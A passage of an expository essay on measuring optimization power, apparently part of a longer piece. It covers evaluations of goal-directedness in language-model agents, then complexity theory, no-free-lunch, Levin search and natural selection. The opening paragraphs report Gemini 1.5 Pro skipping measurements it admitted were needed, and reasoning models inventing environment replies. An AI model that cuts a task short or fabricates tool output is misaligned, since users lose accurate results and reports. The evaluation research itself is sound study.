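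Most models fell short of this standard. All of them took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. The tests date from March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

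Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be optimizing effectively for something else, so a low score is weak evidence that no optimizer is present.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through mazes toward a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

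When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might reasonably conclude that collecting keys was its goal.

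They also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70 percent of the time, and it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. The researchers then checked the model's moves against the map reconstructed by the probe. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were correct on this map, which suggests that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze and not from the lack of a goal.

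This evidence is suggestive, but the 58 percent needs a comparison with chance. There are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering the activity that the probe had read. Altering a single layer had no effect, and the model's choices shifted only when the researchers altered every layer at once. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the map they decoded guides the model's moves.

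## What a rare outcome costs to find: measures from computational complexity

Two outcomes can be equally improbable even if one takes a moment to find and the other takes years. A commenter named Toby raised this objection in October 2008 under Yudkowsky's post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He imagined a program that must output ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. (Yudkowsky's reply treats the task as alternating bits, which also leaves two strings.) A few lines of code can do this. Far more strings of that length would play as a pleasant song, so composing one scores fewer bits, though it is much harder.

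Toby then raised the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If the answer is ten million bits long and only two strings encode it, finding it also scores 9,999,999 bits. He asked whether the two programs really had the same optimization power.

Yudkowsky replied that the repeated bits look easy only because Toby could see a short program that produces them. For someone who submits random strings to a black box and gets only "yes" or "no" back, they would be harder to find than a song. The score measures the size of the target, and Yudkowsky thought people should build any notion of how impressive a feat is on top of it. He had told another commenter, under *Measuring Optimization Power*, that he wasn't trying to measure effort, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. A further reply gave Toby some support,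 arguing that if the black box graded strings from bad to good, the repeated bits would be much easier to find than the song, even for someone who hadn't seen the short program.

Armstrong defended the measure differently in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), arguing that it already accounts for time and memory because a system that runs out of either achieves nothing. For example, an AI scores zero if someone is going to smash it in a year and its exhaustive search needs longer than that. His critic answered that exhaustive search would then get different scores for a ten-minute run and a ten-year run, so the measure isn't well defined until someone specifies the limit. Armstrong agreed that the score applies to a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

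A machine that tries one new setting a second on the lock with 1,048,576 settings has a 0.3 percent chance of opening it within an hour, so it averages 0.07 bits. With a day it averages 1.6 bits, and with a little over twelve days it always scores 20. The locksmith who knows the combination scores 20 bits under every limit. Scores for different time limits therefore distinguish the locksmith from the machine, which a single score can't do if the machine has time to try every setting. The economist Robin Hanson had urged Yudkowsky to think along these lines, using a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs.

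This still doesn't measure how difficult the task is. Another commenter in Armstrong's discussion compared subtraction with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. It is easy to choose subtraction and SAT problems that a random guess is equally likely to solve. A pocket calculator would then get the same score as a machine that solves every SAT problem efficiently, even though such a machine would be a revolutionary invention.

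### The same 80 bits at different prices

Suppose a task has 2⁸⁰ possible answers and exactly one is right. A correct answer scores 80 bits, whatever the task. The table gives the approximate work needed for four such tasks.

| Task | Method | Approximate work | Log₂ of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an input whose hash begins with 80 zeros | Guessing | 1.2 × 10²⁴ guesses | 80 |
| Solve 80 independent linear equations in 80 unknown bits | Elimination | 512,000 steps | 19 |
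| Set 80 switches, with a display showing how many are right | One switch at a time | 81 tries | 6.3 |
| Find the 80-bit number y for which x + y = z | Subtraction | 80 steps | 6.3 |

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. Changing one letter of the input changes the whole string unpredictably, so a near miss gives no hint about where to look next. (Many inputs may have a suitable hash, but each guess has a one in 2⁸⁰ chance, so the score is the same.)

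A system of 80 linear equations in 80 unknowns can be solved by elimination instead of guessing. The first equation is used to remove one unknown from all the others, the second to remove another, and so on. Each of the 80 rounds changes up to 80 equations with up to 80 terms, for a total of about 80³ steps. Doubling the number of equations to 160 multiplies this work by eight, whereas doubling the number of zeros in the hash multiplies the number of guesses by 2⁸⁰.

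### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners pay to find improbable hashes as they compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. A miner's machine combines the proposed block with an arbitrary number, calculates the hash and checks whether it falls below a target. If it doesn't, the machine changes the number and tries again.

The network sets the target through a number called the difficulty. The average number of guesses per block is the difficulty times 2³². *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (BTC Mining Markets, 2026) reports that the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. A block therefore takes about 6.2 × 10²³ guesses, and a valid one scores 79 bits against a random guess. Speed measurements give a similar count. When the difficulty was 144.4 trillion, U.Today's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Jumps 15% in Latest Hashrate Reboot* put the network's speed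 at about 10²¹ guesses a second, or 6 × 10²³ in the ten minutes a block is supposed to take.

Here the bits are the logarithm of the number of guesses needed, because nobody knows a method much better than guessing. Large changes in the number of guesses can therefore change the bits only slightly. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that the difficulty fell by about 20 percent between its record of 155.97 trillion in October 2025 and its low in mid-June 2026. That saved miners about 1.3 × 10²³ guesses per block, but lowered the score by only 0.3 bits.

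The computation a search needs can also be measured by the total number of trials or by the number that have to happen one after another. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score includes neither. A single machine making 200 trillion guesses a second would need about a century to find a block. The network makes the same number of guesses in ten minutes because many machines can guess at the same time without waiting for each other's results. For a miner, the number of sequential trials can therefore be far smaller than the total. As far as anyone knows, the two numbers are equal for someone who has to hash an input, then hash the result, and so on a million times, because each step needs the output of the one before.

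### Counting evaluations

Mathematicians can prove that some searches require many tests if the searcher learns about the options only by testing them. A problem's query complexity is the number of tests the best possible method needs.

In the simplest case, one option out of N is good and all the others look equally bad. Every test gives the same result until the searcher finds the good one, so the searcher loses nothing by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The good option is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average, or about 524,000 for the lock. If the lock's 1,048,576 settings came from 20 on-off switches and each try showed how many were right, 21 tries would always be enough. For these two locks, this proves Legg's objection to Yudkowsky that a tiny target can be trivial to find if the space slopes toward it.

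These results require no unproven assumptions, which is rare for statements about computational difficulty. *The program is still there* (2026) traces them to Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2006) and extends them to the search for computer programs. If several parts of a program must all be right before its score improves, the bound on the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of those parts. If more than one combination of parts is acceptable, the bound is divided by the number of acceptable combinations.

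But query complexity applies only to searchers who can't see the problem's description. Someone who can read the 80 equations doesn't need to test any candidate solutions. When the full description is available, we have to measure how hard a problem is by counting computing steps instead.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

The number of steps a program takes depends on the algorithm as well as the problem, as *Euclidean correlations in combinatorial optimization problems* (2020) points out. Another program might solve the same problem faster. To measure a problem's difficulty, complexity theorists therefore ask how fast the number of steps has to grow with the size of the input, even for the best algorithm.

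An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's size. Elimination does, with a power of 3, but trying all 2ⁿ answers does not. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find out whether a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists, but anyone who has such a route can check it by adding up its distances.

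A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-hard by showing how to translate any problem in NP into a SAT formula in polynomial time. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) lists the travelling-salesman problem and the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold) as further examples. Finding the best solution is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no version of the problem, as *optimizn* (2025) explains, since someone who knows the shortest route also knows whether it is under 1,000 kilometres.

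Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. But nobody has proved that P and NP are different, so most claims that an optimization problem is intractable depend on the assumption that they are.

### What an efficient algorithm can promise: MAX-3SAT

Many optimizers only need a good answer, not the best one. In MAX-3SAT, a formula consists of many clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with three different variables, and the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A random assignment fails a clause only if all three parts are false, which happens one time in eight. Random guessing therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

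A simple algorithm guarantees this fraction. It sets the variables one at a time, choosing for each the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses. This expectation starts at 7/8 of the clauses and never falls, and when the last variable is set, it equals the actual number satisfied.

Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, then for any fraction above 7/8, such as 88 percent, no polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy at least that fraction of the clauses in every formula whose clauses can all be satisfied together. On the hardest formulas, the best efficient algorithms would then guarantee hardly more than setting the variables by coin toss achieves on average.

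The gap is large when this result is converted to bits. For a random formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, the algorithm guarantees only 3,500 satisfied clauses. That scores about 1 bit, because roughly half of all assignments do at least as well. Satisfying all 4,000 scores about 770 bits, if we treat the clauses as independent.

An efficient optimizer can score more than 1 bit on this formula. In complexity theory an algorithm solves a problem only if it succeeds on every instance, as *Where do hard problems really exist?* (2023) explains, so a few very hard formulas are enough to make the whole problem hard. Random formulas with four clauses per variable usually aren't that hard. Local-search programs and methods from statistical physics routinely satisfy every clause in such random formulas, even with many thousands of variables. Similarly, the travelling-salesman problem is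 NP-hard, but in 2006 the program Concorde solved a case with 85,900 points from the layout of a microchip. The solution took more than 136 years of processor time, a tiny fraction of what checking every route would take.

NP-hardness therefore limits what can be guaranteed about an optimizer's performance across all possible cases. Predicting how well it will do in practice requires knowing which cases it will be given.

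### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every search algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. This average doesn't depend on a few awkward cases, but it can't be used to rank algorithms.

In their setting, there are finitely many options and finitely many values that an option can have. A problem f assigns a value to each option. An algorithm tests options one at a time, never tests the same one twice, and may use the values it has seen to choose the next. Let d be a sequence of m values. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

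Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible problems f. Any performance measure that depends only on the values seen, such as the best one so far, therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

Suppose, for example, that three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher may open two of them to look for a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. One searcher always opens A and B. Another follows a more elaborate rule, opening A first, then B if A contained a 0 or C if it contained a 1. For both searchers, each of the four possible sequences (0,0; 0,1; 1,0; and 1,1) occurs in two of the eight cases, so both find a 1 in six of the eight. The elaborate rule doesn't help because the number in A gives no information about the numbers in B and C.

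The same reasoning applies to larger problems. An algorithm that moves toward better values does no better on average than one that moves toward worse values, provided both keep the best option they have tested. If the space is large and has few ties, every algorithm averages about 10.8 bits after 1,024 tests, the same as best-of-1,024 selection.

An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search, on average, over the rest. Nobody can rank optimizers by general ability without specifying, at least roughly, how likely different problems are. Wolpert and Macready describe good performance as a match between an algorithm and that distribution. They add that structure in the problems helps only if the algorithm exploits that particular structure. They also warn against drawing general conclusions from tests on a few sample problems.

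But the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Weighting every possible problem equally means averaging mostly over problems that are pure noise, where similar options are no more likely than any others to have similar values. Few real problems are like that. Equal weight isn't necessary, since the result also holds if we average over every way of assigning one list of values to the options, but it fails for most distributions that favour smooth or regular problems.

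The theorem also counts only tests of new options, not computing time. It doesn't cover algorithms that read a problem's description, such as elimination, or branch and bound, which discards whole groups of options after examining partial solutions. And it concerns averages, so one algorithm may still do better than another in direct comparisons, winning by a wide margin on a few problems and losing by only a small margin on many.

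One could instead give simpler problems more weight, as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does with environments. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter give a problem more weight the shorter the shortest program that computes it. Some algorithms then do better than others on average, but the advantage is quite small for large problems, because many problems are both simple and hard to optimize. "Option 7,391 is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0" is a very short description, but a searcher who doesn't know the number still has to test options until one works. The paper concludes that a problem's Kolmogorov complexity can't by itself measure how difficult it is to optimize.

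### Dividing bits by cost

Yudkowsky accounted for the resources an optimizer uses by dividing its optimization power by them. Hanson objected that this "makes little sense", and Yudkowsky largely agreed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he imagines a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio, but he suspects the second is much better designed.

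The arithmetic of guessing supports him. A 40-bit target takes about 1.1 trillion blind guesses. An 80-bit target takes about a trillion times as many, so a mind that hits it with only two trillion operations must be doing far better than guessing. The ratio also changes as a search goes on, even when the searcher does exactly the same thing each time. Best-of-N selection achieves about 10 bits with 1,024 draws, or about 0.01 bits per draw, and about 20 bits with 1,048,576 draws, or about 0.00002 bits per draw.

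Wolpert and Macready's benchmark avoids this problem by comparing an algorithm with random search that makes the same number of tests, m. The baseline is then best-of-m selection, which lowers the score of a very rare outcome by about log₂ m bits, as with the weaker optimizers discussed earlier. A Bitcoin miner who finds a 79-bit block after an average number of guesses scores only 0.66 bits, as someone who has only guessed should. The person who sets 80 switches in 81 tries scores about 74 bits.

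For an algorithm that doesn't test candidates, we could count computing steps instead, which gives the solution of the 80 equations a score of about 80 − 19 = 61 bits. But a program that just prints a stored answer would then score higher, at about 74 bits, because the count leaves out the work someone else already did to find the answer.

Yudkowsky used a similar case to mock the idea of measuring effort. Researchers had recently written a program that plays provably perfect checkers, so by that argument, he said, playing checkers takes no optimization power. Another commenter replied that having a solution doesn't mean no optimization went into producing it. This seems right, but to apply it we need a way to account for the knowledge a program already contains.

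Yudkowsky ended up proposing a partial ranking instead of a numerical measure. One mind ranks above another if it gets better results from the same resources, and otherwise the two may not be comparable. He has not since revised his numerical measure to account for resources. On the LessWrong wiki page *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, it still depends only on how improbable the result is.

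### Levin's universal search

The mathematician Leonid Levin found a way to charge for stored knowledge and computing time in the same unit. His time-bounded complexity of an object x is

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)] over all programs p that output x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Kolmogorov complexity includes only the length.

The sum in Kt comes from universal search, a method that Levin also invented. Suppose we can recognize a correct answer to a problem but don't know how to find one. Universal search runs every possible program, giving more time to shorter ones. In phase i, each program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. If no program is the beginning of another, a whole phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps. A program of length ℓ that finds and checks the answer in t steps succeeds by phase ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. The phases up to that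 point take at most about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps in total. The logarithm of this is ℓ + log₂ t plus a small constant, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time that universal search would need.

This answers Toby's question about the two strings. If a 200-bit program prints ten million 0s in ten million steps, the string's Kt is at most 200 + 23, or 223 bits. A short program can also find the shortest route through the cities by trying every route, but its running time could add millions of bits. Unless some short program can find the route much faster, its Kt is far higher than that of the string of 0s, although the two strings are equally improbable.

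Yudkowsky came close to this idea in his reply to Toby, where he explained that the repeated bits seem easy because the program for them comes very early in an ordering of all programs. He preferred to measure difficulty "up a meta-level", by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. Universal search does this literally, because it looks for the algorithm and the answer together.

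Universal search is, in one sense, the best possible algorithm for any problem whose answers are easy to check. Its running time grows no faster than that of any program that solves every instance. But it can be slower by a constant factor of about 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. For a program of 30 bits, the factor is about a billion. For one of 300 bits, which is only a few dozen characters, it is about 10⁹⁰, so the search would never finish in practice. The guarantee holds for sufficiently large problems and is almost irrelevant to any that a real machine will be used to solve.

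### The difficulty of a single problem

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, turn Levin's idea into a measure of difficulty. They consider problems in which someone has to maximize a function f within constraints c, to a chosen precision ε. The difficulty is

D = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)] over all programs p that solve the problem.

Unlike NP-hardness, this measure applies to a single instance. But every instance has a trivial solver, a program that just prints the answer. Alpcan and colleagues therefore require a certificate, which is a proof that the answer is correct. Another program must be able to check this proof in polynomial time.

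Their example is to maximize 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, to a precision of 0.001. The answer is x = 1, and the problem is easy because the certificate is a short calculus proof. The slope is zero only at x = −1/6, so the maximum must be there or at one of the two ends, and the function is larger at 1 than at either of the other points.

The researchers also prove limits on D. Exhaustive search solves any problem of this kind, so if A is the set of points to check, then

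D ≤ k + log₂(|A| + C),

where |A| is the number of points, C is the cost of listing them and k is a constant. If only one point is best and all are equally likely under the baseline, log₂ |A| is exactly Yudkowsky's score for finding it. In the example there are about 2,000 points, so the score is 11 bits. Apart from the overheads, then, bits of optimization set an upper limit on how difficult a problem can be. The hash comes close to its limit as far as anyone knows, while the 80 equations are far below theirs.

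A program that stores a typical answer must be about log₂ |A| bits long, while one that searches for it takes about |A| steps, which adds the same number of bits to D. Alpcan and colleagues give this symmetry as a reason for adding program length to the logarithm of running time.

The lower limit is much weaker. It relies only on the fact that checking a proof requires reading the problem. If the checking time grows as the square of the proof's length, a problem with a million-bit description has a difficulty of at least 10 bits. The theorem doesn't determine where the difficulty lies between 10 bits and the upper limit.

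Requiring a certificate has a side effect that the researchers don't discuss. A program might quickly find the shortest route through a set of cities but have no short proof that it is the shortest. D then mostly measures how hard the proof is. That suits a mathematician who wants the proof, but a delivery driver can use the route without one.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, D can be computed in principle, by running every program up to the relevant length and time. This takes about as long as solving the problem by universal search, so D can't be used to predict that a problem will need a lot of computation. Alpcan and colleagues list practical approximations of D as an open question. They also mention that D leaves out the computing resources an algorithm uses, such as many processors working in parallel, and that accepting a small risk of a wrong answer may greatly reduce the work needed.

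D also depends on what the solver knows at the start. If the solver already has a program for solving linear equations, D doesn't include that program's length. Like Kosoy's measure, D depends on the choice of programming language too, and for an 80-bit problem that choice could affect D more than the problem's difficulty does.

### Ranking predictors by the running times they defeat

In 2011, AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed a measure that applies to a system instead of a problem. Two programs, a predictor and an evader, play a repeated game in which each outputs a 0 or a 1 every round. The predictor tries to match the evader's bit, the evader tries to avoid a match, and both can see all earlier rounds. The predictor wins if, after some round, it is always right.

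No program can predict every evader, because an evader with enough time can simulate the predictor, see its next output and do the opposite. But a predictor can eventually predict every evader that stays within a given time limit. It lists all programs that obey the limit and uses the first one that fits the evader's past moves. Each mistake eliminates a program from the list, and after finitely many mistakes the predictor reaches one that is right from then on.

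A predictor is more capable in this game if it can handle evaders whose running times grow faster. Hibbard defined a sequence of functions, each growing at least as fast as the one before, and scored a predictor by the highest function in the sequence for which it defeats every evader that stays within that running time. Samuel Allen Alexander and Hibbard later kept the general idea of measuring predictors by growth rates, but considered this particular sequence somewhat arbitrary and worked out several alternatives. One uses big-O notation, in which two running times count as equivalent if each is eventually at most a constant multiple of the other. This version sorts predictors into classes instead of giving each a number. Some classes can't be ranked against each other, because for some pairs of functions, neither always outgrows the other.

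This approach avoids part of the no-free-lunch problem because it requires a predictor to defeat every evader within the limit, so it needs no probabilities for different evaders. But this requirement makes the score very sensitive to a single loss. A predictor that loses only to an evader that always outputs 0 gets the lowest score, even if it defeats every other polynomial-time evader. A predictor can also make any finite number of mistakes without lowering its score, so one that learns in ten rounds may rank no higher than one that takes longer than the age of the universe to learn.

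Growth rates can also mislead when the size of a task is fixed. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, and one that takes 1.01ⁿ steps runs in exponential time. For n = 1,000, the polynomial algorithm needs 10³⁰ steps and the exponential one about 21,000. The exponential algorithm still takes fewer steps until n reaches about 9,200. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, makes a related objection to the inference from complexity theory that AI systems can never be much more capable than humans. It argues that this inference ignores constant factors and the possibility of adding more resources, and that a small advantage in ability may bring a disproportionately large gain in results.

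## Natural selection as a test case: bits per generation and hard fitness landscapes

Biologists can model natural selection precisely enough to calculate how many bits it gains in each generation. Their answers range from one bit to many thousands, mostly because different biologists make different assumptions about sex and how genes combine. Computer scientists have asked how many generations selection needs to find an improvement at all.

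### One bit per generation

Suppose half of all offspring survive and selection alone determines which half. If one offspring in 1,024 carries a certain gene variant, at most one survivor in 512 can carry it. The variant's share can at most double each generation, so it needs at least 10 generations to spread to everyone. The chance of randomly picking a carrier from the original population was 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits, so selection has supplied at most 1 bit per generation.

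More generally, if a fraction f of the offspring survive, no type's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/f. The KL divergence of the survivors from the offspring is the average logarithm of these growth factors, so it can't exceed log₂(1/f). For a couple with N offspring, two of whom survive on average, the limit is log₂(N/2), which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for 16. Accidental deaths lower the real figure because they don't favour any type.

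In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura gave the limit of 1 bit per generation for a population that doubles before selection. He defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. This measure is close to Yudkowsky's score.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) restates the limit of log₂(N/2) that Worden derived in 1995 for the information in a species' observable traits. A species whose members all have blue eyes has 1 more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds 1 bit. All the traits of a species share the limit, so Worden concludes that the design of the human brain has gained less than 1 bit per generation. Over two million years of 20-year generations, that is less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes.

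He allows for short-term exceptions. If moles had lost their eyes because a single gene switched off eye development, their descendants could regain a complex organ within a few generations. He also admits that his proof for sexually reproducing species wasn't rigorous.

### What recombination adds

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a much higher limit. Each genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, in which offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

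The square root comes from the spread of fitness. In random genomes, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G, which is about 4,000 more good positions in a genome of 100 million. Mating then shuffles the survivors' good and bad positions, which restores most of the spread. Selection can therefore raise the average by a similar amount in the next generation. Without recombination, the survivors' descendants become more and more alike, and further gains require new mutations.

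MacKay counts each additional good position as one bit, which exaggerates the early gains. After one generation, each position is good with probability 0.50004 instead of 0.5, so the KL divergence from random genomes totals only 0.46 bits, which is within the old limit. But the divergence grows with the square of the shift from 0.5. The table assumes a very large population and complete shuffling in every generation.

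| Generations | Additional good positions | Bits of divergence with recombination | Most bits possible with selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 46 | 10 |
| 100 | 400,000 | 4,600 | 100 |

Every position becomes good after about 20,000 generations, which is an average of about 5,000 bits per generation.

Eliminating half of the offspring can gain more than 1 bit because the table compares the survivors with random genomes, whereas the one-bit limit compares them with the other offspring of the same generation. Once good variants are slightly more common across the genome, the fittest half of the offspring combine unusually many of them, and such combinations are extremely rare among random genomes.

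Worden accepts that MacKay's conclusion follows from his model, but calls it absurd to assume that the benefits of good positions add up. A protein's fold isn't a sum of separate contributions from its parts. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum.

Multiplying the effects of genes instead of adding them doesn't restore the lower limit, because survival in MacKay's model depends only on how individuals rank, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If every good gene multiplies fitness by 1.01, ranking individuals by fitness gives the same order as ranking them by their number of good genes. Worden's objection is stronger when a part is useless or harmful without certain others, because mating can then break up combinations that work. MacKay also tried a model with interactions between pairs of positions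 and still found the fast rate, but Worden considers those interactions too mild to be realistic.

### A limit of 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky used Worden's limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) to estimate how much meaningful DNA a species can keep. He combined it with the principle of "one mutation, one death", which holds that mild mutations eventually cause as many deaths as severe ones. For example, a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million DNA bases in each generation, so Yudkowsky concluded that 1 bit of selection could protect at most about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

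Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check his argument, and the results didn't match it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, whereas the argument implies that it scales only with the inverse.

A wiki page on LessWrong explains the error. Even if each mutation causes one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because individuals with more harmful mutations than average are more likely to die. Suppose a genome has G meaningful bases and an error rate of μ, so it acquires Gμ new errors per generation. If mating is random and the worse half always dies, selection can remove roughly √G errors per generation. New errors and removals balance when Gμ = √G, or G = 1/μ². With μ = 10⁻⁸, this gives 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times more than the 3 billion in the human genome.

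The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned whether the number of functional bases has to match the number of bits that selection supplied. A cell might copy a useful stretch of DNA many times with small changes, creating many functional bases from little information. Yudkowsky agreed this could happen but replied that selection would still have to protect every functional base from copying errors.

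Aaronson also noticed that the argument could be tested, since it implied that no organism should have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that small changes typically lower fitness in at least 7 percent of the human genome. That is about 210 million bases, or roughly 50 megabytes, which is twice the limit. Yudkowsky's inputs were too rough for a factor of two to refute his calculation, so the failed simulation is the stronger evidence against it. He withdrew the figure but still thought that about 1 bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

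### Information as distance from neutral evolution

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) derive a limit that covers both the slow and the fast results. Their baseline is neutral evolution, in which the same population changes through mutation and chance without selection. Removing the optimizer, which is often hard to define, here just means giving every genotype the same fitness. They measure accumulated information as the KL divergence D(ψ ‖ φ), where ψ is the distribution of outcomes with selection and φ is the distribution without it.

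An outcome can be the mix of genotypes in the whole population, the genotype of one random individual, or an observable trait. The information in a trait can't exceed the information in the genotype, which can't exceed the information in the population. If selection fixes n DNA positions and leaves the rest random, the genotype contains 2n bits.

To limit the growth of this divergence, the researchers calculate how strongly selection affects the choice of each parent. A genotype g with frequency x and relative fitness w has probability x under neutral evolution and xw with selection. The divergence between these two distributions is

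C = Σ x w log₂ w,

summed over all genotypes. They call C the cost of selection, because differences in fitness require some individuals to leave fewer offspring. A population of N individuals chooses N parents if reproduction is asexual, or 2N if every offspring has two parents chosen by selection. The information can therefore grow by at most NC or 2NC bits per generation on average. When only the fitter half breeds, C is 1 bit, so even the lower of these limits is N bits per generation instead of 1.

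A population comes near this limit only if selection is weak. Suppose one individual in an asexual population of 100 carries a new beneficial variant. By chance alone, the variant would have a 1/100 probability of eventually taking over. If only its carrier can breed, the variant is certain to take over, and the population gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost of selection is also 6.6 bits. Weak selection, which improves the variant's chances only slightly, can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost, though far fewer bits in total. Strong selection is less efficient because it also forces the variant to take over in a single generation, which adds no information to the final outcome. According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because their models left out chance.

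With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, the human lineage could in principle gain 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations. That is a tenth of the genome's maximum capacity. A limit of 1 bit per generation would allow only a million bits over the same period. Hledík and colleagues doubt that the larger gain happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations.

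Keeping information also has a cost, because mutation keeps erasing it. For a single gene with two variants, strong selection maintains about (ln 2)/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is now the gene's mutation rate. Weak selection maintains up to

N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

In a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes and free recombination, selection barely affected each gene and maintained only about 0.09 bits in it, but the trait that depended on all 1,000 genes contained 88 bits. Selection used 0.0012 bits per generation, close to the theoretical minimum. Strong selection would have required about 50 times as much per bit maintained. Without recombination, populations maintain less information for the same number of bits used per generation.

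These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from measurements of living populations. Other researchers have measured how strongly random stretches of DNA switch on genes in yeast and *E. coli*. Such measurements could supply the neutral baseline for a real trait, but nobody can yet use the theory to say how much information a whole genome contains.

### Do the bits track fitness?

Even in MacKay's simple model, equal gains in fitness don't correspond to equal numbers of bits. Each of the first hundred generations adds about 4,000 good positions, but the divergence rises by 0.46 bits in the first generation and by about 91 bits in the hundredth. In a stable population, selection is still needed to maintain fitness and information, even though neither increases.

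Counting the DNA positions that selection protects can be far more misleading. Peck and Waxman show this with the NK model, in which each of N positions affects fitness in a way that depends on K others. In the extreme case, every position interacts with every other, and changing one letter gives the genome an unrelated fitness. With 5 million positions, a population accumulates only about 17 beneficial mutations before no single change is an improvement. Any further single change then lowers fitness, so counting protected positions gives 10 million bits, although almost all the letters are still the random ones the population started with.

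Peck and Waxman instead define "reproductive information" by how much the theory of natural selection shortens the description of an organism's type. They prove that it is within 4 bits of log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as the one observed. This is functional information with fitness as the function, and has the same form as Yudkowsky's score. In the extreme NK case, a population stops at a genome fitter than all its 15 million neighbours. Such a genome is like the best of 15 million random draws, so it typically scores about 25 bits.

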